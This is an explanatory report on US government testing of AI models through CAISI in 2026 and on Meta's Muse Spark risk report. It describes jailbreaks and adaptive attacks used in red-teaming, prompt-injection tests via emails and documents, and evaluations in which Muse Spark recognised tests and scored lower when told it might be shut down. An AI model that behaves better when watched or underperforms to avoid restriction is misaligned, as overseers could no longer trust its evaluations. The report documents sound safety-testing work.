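# The US government's June 2026 request that Meta submit its AI models for federal review

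## How the US government came to test AI models

On 23 June 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was pressing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to let the federal government test its AI models. According to the paper, Meta was the only major US developer that had not signed an agreement to allow this. No law required it to. The administration had begun its term by revoking the previous president's rules on AI safety.

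The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the tests, which include checks of what a chatbot knows about bioweapons. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than a century. NIST has had the job since 2023, though the president and the office's mission have changed since then and the office has been renamed twice.

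### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The label has no fixed threshold. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), came close to a legal definition with the term "dual-use foundation model". The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do very well, or could easily be modified to do very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

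A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the developer's services, as they do with ChatGPT.

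Developers also add safeguards to their models, such as training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and filters that block them. These safeguards do not remove the underlying ability. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still have the knowledge, and a user may get past the refusal by rewording the request. Biden's order therefore counted a model as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards. CAISI's evaluators apply the same reasoning. According to NIST's statement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can examine a model's capabilities thoroughly.

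Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because it is the last chance to change what the public gets. Once people have downloaded a model, they can train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall their copies. The developer of a closed model can still tighten its filters or cut off access after launch.

Once a model's weights are public, the government can examine them without anyone's permission. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, according to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It had earlier examined the Chinese model DeepSeek and judged it weak on accuracy, security and cost, as Nextgov/FCW noted in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. An agreement with a developer gives evaluators time with a model before its release and, if the model is closed, access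 to a version without its safeguards.

### Why a government would want to look first

Biden's order listed three dangers from AI models. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might automatically find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets. It might also escape human control by deceiving the people who oversee it.

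For weapons risks, evaluators use the term "uplift" to mean how much further a person gets with the model than without it. The comparison matters because much dangerous information is already in libraries and journals, and a model that only repeats it adds little. Methods for measuring uplift are still being developed, and NIST is accepting comments on draft guidance until 22 February 2027.

Developers run tests of this kind themselves, but one argument for government testing is that the government has knowledge companies lack. Much of the science relevant to nuclear devices is secret, so a company cannot easily check whether a model's answer about one is correct, while the Department of Energy's national laboratories can. Another is that a company may interpret a borderline result in its model's favor because it has spent heavily on the model and wants to launch it.

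### The institute of 2023 and the agreements of 2024

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. Using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing dual-use foundation models. The companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of their own red-teaming, a structured search for a system's flaws that often involves attacking it as an adversary would. Until the department wrote its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order did not require companies to let the government test their models.

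Two days later, on 1 November, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced the body that would run them, a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The announcement came during an international AI summit in Britain. The institute would lead federal work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The department also wanted it to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content and provide test environments for outside researchers. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told the summit audience that she would almost certainly call on many of them to take part, as Sandle and Shepardson reported in *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (2023).

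Neither the order nor the announcement gave the institute a right to companies' models, so it needed their agreement. Meta and other leading companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, but the first agreements on access came on 29 August 2024. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, called the agreements "just the start". Under them, the institute and each company would also research together how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest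 safety improvements to both companies.

Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement set no minimum period between the handover of a model and its launch, and it included no promise by either company to delay a launch if the tests went badly. The government gained an early look at the models and a channel for advice.

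That November the institute formed a taskforce with other agencies called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists first members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. They included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service. The institute chaired the taskforce, and the members were to build tests and run red-teaming exercises together. This arrangement lets an office inside a standards agency examine a model for nuclear or biological risks without employing a full set of weapons experts. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

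### From safety institute to CAISI

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th among 78 entries, on subjects from immigration and Covid-19 to Arctic drilling, and the preamble does not mention AI. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump also ordered officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered that aim.

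The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the compulsory reports. The institute remained, although the Commerce Department had set it up at Biden's direction, partly to carry out work his order assigned. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, so they did not depend on the order's compulsory powers.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, kept the testing but changed its rationale. At an awards ceremony on 27 May 2025, he described a place where people could ask whether someone had checked a model and whether it was safe. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as adding, "And we're not going to regulate it." On 3 June, he announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations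 have been used under the guise of national security".

The new mission kept parts of the old one. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples omit the third danger in Biden's order, a model that evades human control, though "such as" could include it. They also omit the work on authenticating AI-generated content.

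The larger change was in the department's approach to other countries. In 2023 it wanted the institute to align its work with that of similar bodies in allied countries. Lutnick instead gave CAISI the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". He also asked it to evaluate rival countries' AI systems, including checking them for hidden backdoors, and to track the state of international competition.

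The name has since changed again, presumably because of an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October news reports were calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mission list on the centre's page is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The office was still called CAISI in June 2026, when the administration was pressing Meta.

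### What CAISI can and cannot do

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. It can test models before and after launch, bring in specialists from other agencies and share the findings with developers. Lutnick's mission list includes only unclassified evaluations, but the May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST calls the changes developers make as a result "voluntary product improvements".

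CAISI has no power to make a company hand over a model or to stop a release. NIST's page on the centre does not say this explicitly, but the work it lists is drafting guidelines, helping industry write voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements and running evaluations, none of which involves licences, subpoenas or orders to hold a model back. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that no federal law had established broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. NIST as a whole works by making recommendations, and Thomas Leithauser, a legal analyst at the information company Wolters Kluwer, told News From The States that this is why Congress likes it.

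Other parts of the government can coerce AI companies. During 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in either decision, and concludes that the centre has the right expertise but "lacks money, authority and influence". The review procedure that Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 is separate from both these actions and companies' agreements with CAISI.

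Congress could fix some of the centre's weaknesses. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put the centre into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 16 June, a week before the news about Meta, would have the commerce secretary establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days of enactment. As of that month, the centre's name and mission came from the commerce secretary, and another secretary could change both.

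Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre with him around April. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

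Voluntary testing has supporters. When the May 2026 agreements were announced, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work and praised it for convening companies on a voluntary basis. A developer that risks no penalty has less reason to hide a model's faults from testers, but also less reason to take part. By the time those agreements were announced, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all signed, but Meta had not.

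## April and May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI join OpenAI and Anthropic

### Mythos and the White House

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and declined to release it to the public. Such a model can help developers fix those flaws, but it is just as useful to attackers who want to exploit them. Anthropic warned of a possible reckoning for cybersecurity, according to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026).

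The White House wanted to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos model and also wanted the government to use it. It opposed Anthropic's plan to give more users access, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal (2026). But the National Security Agency was already using Mythos, according to The Decoder, and the White House was drafting guidance that would let other agencies adopt new Anthropic models. The guidance had to get around the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" about two months earlier and effectively blacklisted it, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports.

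On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order on AI oversight. The order would set up a working group of technology executives and officials to consider ways to review new models before release, possibly including a formal government review. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) reported that the plan followed Britain's approach. Some officials wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block them. A White House official called talk of an order speculation.

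The Times called Mythos the immediate catalyst, but also cited public anxiety about jobs, energy costs and mental health, and concern in both parties in Congress. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had championed deregulation, had left that role in March. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had stepped in and were telling associates they planned to take a more active role. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes one framework under discussion, in which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of its two sources said work on the framework had begun before Mythos came out.

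A policy that relied on Anthropic holding back one model was unlikely to last, because other developers were catching up. Axios wrote on 5 May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos. CAISI's measurements, published that July in NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), only partly support this. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles but clearly worse at building working attacks from known flaws.

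How far the administration changed its mind is debatable. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that the order Trump signed in June took such a light touch that worry about Mythos had changed the overall approach very little. That seems right in terms of legal obligation. But the administration had revoked Biden's reporting rules on its first day, and fifteen months later its officials were discussing how to see models before their launch.

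### The agreements of 5 May

The day after the Times report, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. NIST worded this so loosely that Nextgov/FCW described the three new agreements as the renegotiated ones. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson clarified that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

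Almost everything publicly known about the terms comes from the NIST announcement. The agreements allow testing before and after release, often on versions with safeguards reduced or removed, as well as other research on the models. Evaluators from across the government may take part, including in classified settings, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. The agreements also support information sharing between each company and the government, and any resulting product changes are voluntary. NIST added that the agreements are flexible enough to allow a quick response as AI advances, which probably means the parties can change what they test without signing a new agreement.

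NIST did not publish the agreements, and none of the five seems to have been released in full since. Outsiders therefore do not know how long before a launch a company must hand over a model, which models the agreement covers, how the government must protect what it receives, or how either side can end the arrangement. The five texts may also differ. When a company hesitates to sign, as Meta later did, outsiders cannot tell which clause is the obstacle.

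The plan to work with developers on testing predates Mythos. NIST's announcement, which does not mention the model, says the older agreements were renegotiated to bring them into line with the commerce secretary's June 2025 directives for CAISI and Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Mythos may well have sped up the signings, since the timing fits and Claims Journal presents the model as the backdrop.

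People at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House's wider effort partly to avoid "more draconian steps" and partly to get defensive tools to the people who protect computer networks. An agreement could also expose a company to legal risk. The AI Action Plan encourages regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, and Claims Journal raised the possibility that wider testing would lead to new enforcement. A company that lets the government test its model might be helping to build a case against itself, although no such case is known to have come from a CAISI evaluation.

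CAISI was in some disorder at the time. Its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who was reportedly pushed out after four days.

### How CAISI evaluates a model

CAISI's reports on Chinese models give the clearest public account of its method. They compare the Chinese models with American ones and explain how CAISI ran both, though these were not tests under an agreement.

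The evaluators first get the model running, through a cloud service if it is closed or on their own servers if it is open-weight. They then try to reproduce one or two of the developer's published scores. If they cannot, they have probably configured something incorrectly, and their later results would make the model look weaker than it is.

CAISI tests a model on several benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), which assessed a Chinese model from that April, used nine, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not select the ones on which the model did badly. This precaution is useful because CAISI's mission puts it on the US side of the competition with China.

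Some of CAISI's tests are secret because published questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well by recalling the answers. CAISI therefore built PortBench, an unpublished benchmark in which a model must rewrite a software tool in a different programming language and is scored on hidden checks. The secrecy made a difference with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks the company chose to report, but performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old, on CAISI's suite.

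CAISI has also begun to get tests from outside. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. It is meant to help agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

To compare models fairly on tasks that take many steps, CAISI runs each one in the same scaffold, a program that lets the model use tools, see the results and try again. Each model also gets the same budget of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. For PortBench the budget was one million tokens, counted by a formula that gives the most weight to the model's own output.

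Safeguards, both the refusals trained into a model and the filters around it, can also lower test scores. If a filter stops a model halfway through a hacking task, the task counts as a failure, and the score reflects the filter more than the model's skill. With the filter off, the score is closer to what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the filter or stolen the weights.

CAISI's published tests keep some safeguards on. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, it ran versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off but the trained refusals intact, so even those scores may understate what the models can do. Its unpublished tests may use models with fewer safeguards, since NIST says developers sometimes remove them altogether.

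To put the results on one scale, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models, then expresses ability in points. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve around 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. To convert a score into a lag in months, CAISI finds when American models reached the same level.

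The formula uses one number to describe a model, which is a strong assumption because a model may be excellent at algebra and poor at hacking. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, which is reasonable, though other weightings are possible. CAISI now also fits a separate scale for hacking.

NIST says developers get information-sharing and regular feedback in return, but gives no details. Presumably a company learns how its model performed and where its safeguards failed. American developers evidently get their results in private. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but its NIST news page lists only a handful, and the ones from 2026 all concern Chinese models.

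### A worked example: GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, a week before the news about Meta, and NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment of it on 17 July. The assessment is a good example because its comparison models include Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. CAISI tested Mythos Preview with its filters off, and could hardly have had that access without Anthropic's cooperation. The table gives the results in percent for seven of the nine benchmarks.

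| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
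| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The results depend heavily on the benchmark. GLM-5.2 is level with the American models or slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on the last two rows, where scores can differ little because nearly every model gets nearly everything right. The gaps are large on the long practical tasks at the top.

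ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, shows most directly why officials worried about Mythos. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can within 300 messages. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choosing. Mythos Preview reached more than half of the milestones and GLM-5.2 about a fifth.

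CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old, and in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was about four months old. CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed it roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding.

A second set of tests covered safeguards and security. CAISI left the American models' filters on for these, as ordinary users would find them. It gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The model refused most of them either way. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building real attacks but don't state a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than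 the American models did.

CAISI also tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an assistant. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Attacks tailored to the model by an automated system were more successful, although GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models in the test did.

For Z.ai's users, the safeguard results are a best case. The tests only measure how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting, and people can also strip the refusals out of an open-weight model. A developer about to publish a model's weights would therefore learn more from the capability scores.

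### What the tests can and cannot show

A model that builds a working attack in the laboratory has shown that it can, whatever its developer says. A low score is weaker evidence, since a different prompt or a larger budget might have raised it. GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Its ExploitBench score also varied, from 21.4% in the July report to 24% in another CAISI publication days later. That difference is almost three times the standard error of the first figure, so the most likely explanation is some change in the set-up.

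NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a test closer to a real attack. CAISI and its British counterpart had Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them completed it in six or seven of ten attempts.

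The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They were careful not to claim more, because their network had no defenders, setting off an alarm had no consequences for the attacker, and the designers had deliberately built in a route to the end. A real company might be much harder to break into, or easier if nobody had updated its software for years, but the test results can't show which.

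Benchmarks have a more general weakness. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of NIST's statistical guidance, a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions can differ from its accuracy on similar questions in general, and evaluators need different calculations for the two. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

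The published reports also don't cover all the concerns behind them. CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct. The report doesn't show whether the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Officials may study that in classified settings without publishing the results.

None of the three reports includes a passing score. CAISI ranks models and describes what they did, but it leaves others to decide how much hacking ability is too much for a public release. The parts of the May 2026 agreements that NIST made public set no limit either, so the companies that signed agreed to have their models tested without a published standard to meet.

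### Amazon and Nvidia

The claim that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement depends on which companies count as major. Quartz (2026), citing the Times, named the same five companies as NIST. That list does not include Amazon or Nvidia, which also build models.

Amazon's case is more awkward because AWS, its cloud business, calls its Nova Premier a frontier model. AWS reports that its own experts and independent evaluators tested whether the model could help with weapons, hacking or automated AI research. In the centre's early days as the AI Safety Institute, Amazon also promised it $5 million in computing credits to develop ways of testing models. Neither the credits nor the independent testing is an agreement to give the government early access to Amazon's models.

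The chipmaker Nvidia also makes the open Nemotron models. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that at the end of June 2026 the software company Palantir was offering American agencies a system that runs on these models. Since CAISI can download open models, an agreement with Nvidia would matter mainly before release.

There seems to be no public announcement of a CAISI agreement with either company, though one could still exist. The NIST news page has no entry for one, but it has no entry for the agreements of 5 May either. Amazon's absence from a separate White House commitment in September 2026 is also weak evidence that it has no agreement. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement, but it stayed out of that commitment too, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

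Journalists differed on which companies counted as major AI developers. In May, Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier lab now took part in the government's testing, which was true only if Meta was not one of them. Seven weeks later, the Times counted Meta as major but left out Amazon and Nvidia. It called Meta the last holdout, which is accurate for the six companies it counted, but on the public record at least two other American companies were building models without an announced agreement.

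## April 2026: Meta's closed model Muse Spark and its risk tests

Until April 2026 the government could examine Meta's main models without asking the company, because Meta published the weights of its Llama models. Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April, is closed, so government testers need Meta's help to examine it without its safeguards.

### From Llama to Muse Spark

Critics panned Llama 4 when it came out in April 2025. Meta later admitted that it had used special, unreleased versions of the model to raise its benchmark scores (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data and tests for AI models, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose first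 model was Muse Spark.

Muse Spark was also Meta's first reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in steps before answering. At launch, it powered the Meta AI assistant. Meta planned to let a few partners connect their own software to it and hoped to publish the weights of later versions.

Muse Spark came close behind the leading models in the scores Meta published. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, it scored 89.5%, against 92.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It beat all three on a hard set of health questions. Kahn notes that Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

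### Meta's rules for releasing a model

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated the day before the launch, describes how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta describes threat scenarios for each, such as one in which a small group with little or moderate skill learns to carry out complex biological work.

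Meta rates a model's risk before adding safeguards. The rating is "high" if releasing the model could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. Meta defines a substantial contribution as being a material factor in the outcome. The rating is "critical" if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Any other model is "moderate or lower". Meta may release a high-risk model only after showing that safeguards reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower.

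The first version of these rules, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, committed the company to stop developing a model whose critical risk it could not mitigate. According to the new version's change log, the instruction for critical-risk models changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the instruction for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A model can also be rated high-risk more easily now, because the old criterion of uniquely enabling an attack is harder to establish than a substantial contribution to one.

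The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk, who reports to the chief AI officer, can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Wang, as chief AI officer, therefore oversaw both the lab that built Muse Spark and the decision to release it. The framework does not require an outside body to consent to a release.

### The high-risk finding

Meta promised in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) to publish its test results, including where its evaluations fell short. The results are in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April. Meta's tests covered the model alone, a "helpful-only" version without the safety training, and the finished Meta AI service with its filters and product instructions.

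Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, about level with GPT-5.4 and well above the expert baseline. On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, the helpful-only version scored 88.4%, while experts who tried some of the questions scored about 60%. These scores are hard to interpret because vaccine researchers need much of the knowledge these tests measure.

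Meta therefore worked with Faculty, an AI consultancy, on 44 tasks that represent steps where would-be attackers usually get stuck. Some involve making a chemical agent or obtaining and growing a biological one, and others involve practical matters such as planning and secrecy. Meta ran the tasks on an isolated computer cluster. Even the helpful-only model refused many requests, so the testers used a jailbreak. They asked for complete procedures, and another AI model graded up to ten answers per task using a rubric written by experts. Meta called the help "possibly enabling" if the average score reached 50% and "likely enabling" if it reached 70%.

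The table shows how many tasks reached at least the lower mark. Meta did not name the open-weight models it used for comparison.

| Tasks | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Open-weight model A | Open-weight model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Planning and operations | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

The biological figure for Muse Spark comes from Meta's chart. The text beside the chart gives 53%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 16.

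From these tests, Meta concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to a chemical or biological attack, and it rated the model without safeguards as high risk. That is a weaker claim than that the model would help an attacker succeed. The tests graded written answers, and the experts disagreed about how good an answer must be to matter in practice. They also disagreed about which mistakes would be fatal to an attempt, so Meta left those mistakes out of the scores. An answer could therefore earn 70% of the points and still contain a fatal mistake. But Meta treats the scores as a lower bound because the model had no tools or internet access. A second group of consultants read some of the answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers.

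Meta's framework compares what attackers could do with AI to what they could do without any general-purpose AI. Attackers can already download open-weight model A, which did about as well as Muse Spark, but under the framework that is not a reason to conclude that Muse Spark added little danger.

### What the safeguards stopped

Meta based its case for release on its safeguards. On BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, the finished Meta AI service refused 98.0% of the harmful requests, compared with 95.4% for Opus 4.6, 74.7% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's framework gives 80% as an example of an acceptable refusal rate, or 40% when the requests use common jailbreaks. Meta AI's lowest refusal rate against five such jailbreaks was 92.6%.

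Those jailbreaks were fixed templates, but a determined attacker would adapt. Meta also tried an adaptive attack on a broader set of 202 harmful requests. It began with simple attacks and progressed to an AI attacker that could converse with the model for up to five turns and change its approach after each failure. By the end, the attacks had succeeded on 52% of the requests to Meta AI, compared with 31.7% for Opus 4.6, 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

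Muse Spark on its own did better than the finished product, at 44.6%. Meta traced most of the difference to the product's instructions, which made the model more likely to comply. Before Meta revised those instructions, the figure for Meta AI was 63%.

Meta gives no separate result for weapons requests in this test, and it only planned to look into adaptive attacks on its chemical and biological safeguards. The test also assumed that attackers could send requests automatically, which is much harder through a chat window, and it left out Meta's monitoring of users. The 52% figure may well overstate the real risk. Still, there is much less evidence that the safeguards would stop a skilled and patient attacker than that they stop a direct request.

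### Hacking and loss of control

Under the framework, a model that solves at least 75% of simple hacking puzzles in any category within ten attempts must undergo harder tests. Muse Spark met that threshold, solving 86.4% of the 198 puzzles in Meta's own collection. It was still well behind the best models. On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional competitions, it succeeded in 65.4% of single attempts, compared with 93% for Opus 4.6.

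Muse Spark scored 43.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic had reported 66.6% for Opus 4.6. To check whether different tools caused the gap, Meta ran Opus 4.6 in Meta's own set-up, where it scored 72.2%.

In private tests by the security company Irregular, Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 challenges that each involved one kind of hacking skill, but completed none of ten attacks that required moving through a network. It sometimes broke into the first machine but failed to reach the next. Meta rated the cyber risk as moderate or lower. Muse Spark trailed a model that Anthropic already sold, and in the same month Anthropic withheld another model, Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability.

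To assess the risk of loss of control, Meta asked whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research so much that safety testing fell behind, or hide its behaviour from testers and monitors. Meta judged the model too limited to do either. On 30 machine-learning competitions, the model earned a medal in 15.8% of attempts, below the 60% at which Meta would become concerned.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. This is a concern because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it will in use. Meta found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. Muse Spark's output raised the possibility of a test in 19.8% of cases on public benchmarks but only 2.0% on Meta's internal ones.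 The rate was never above 2.1% on the dual-use chemistry and biology tests that Meta checked.

In a separate experiment, Meta also told the model that it might be restricted or shut down if it showed too much biological knowledge. Its scores on chemical and biological questions fell by two to four percentage points on average, though the drop was statistically significant on only two of six question sets. Meta concedes that such tests cannot rule out a model clever enough to fake a believable set of results.

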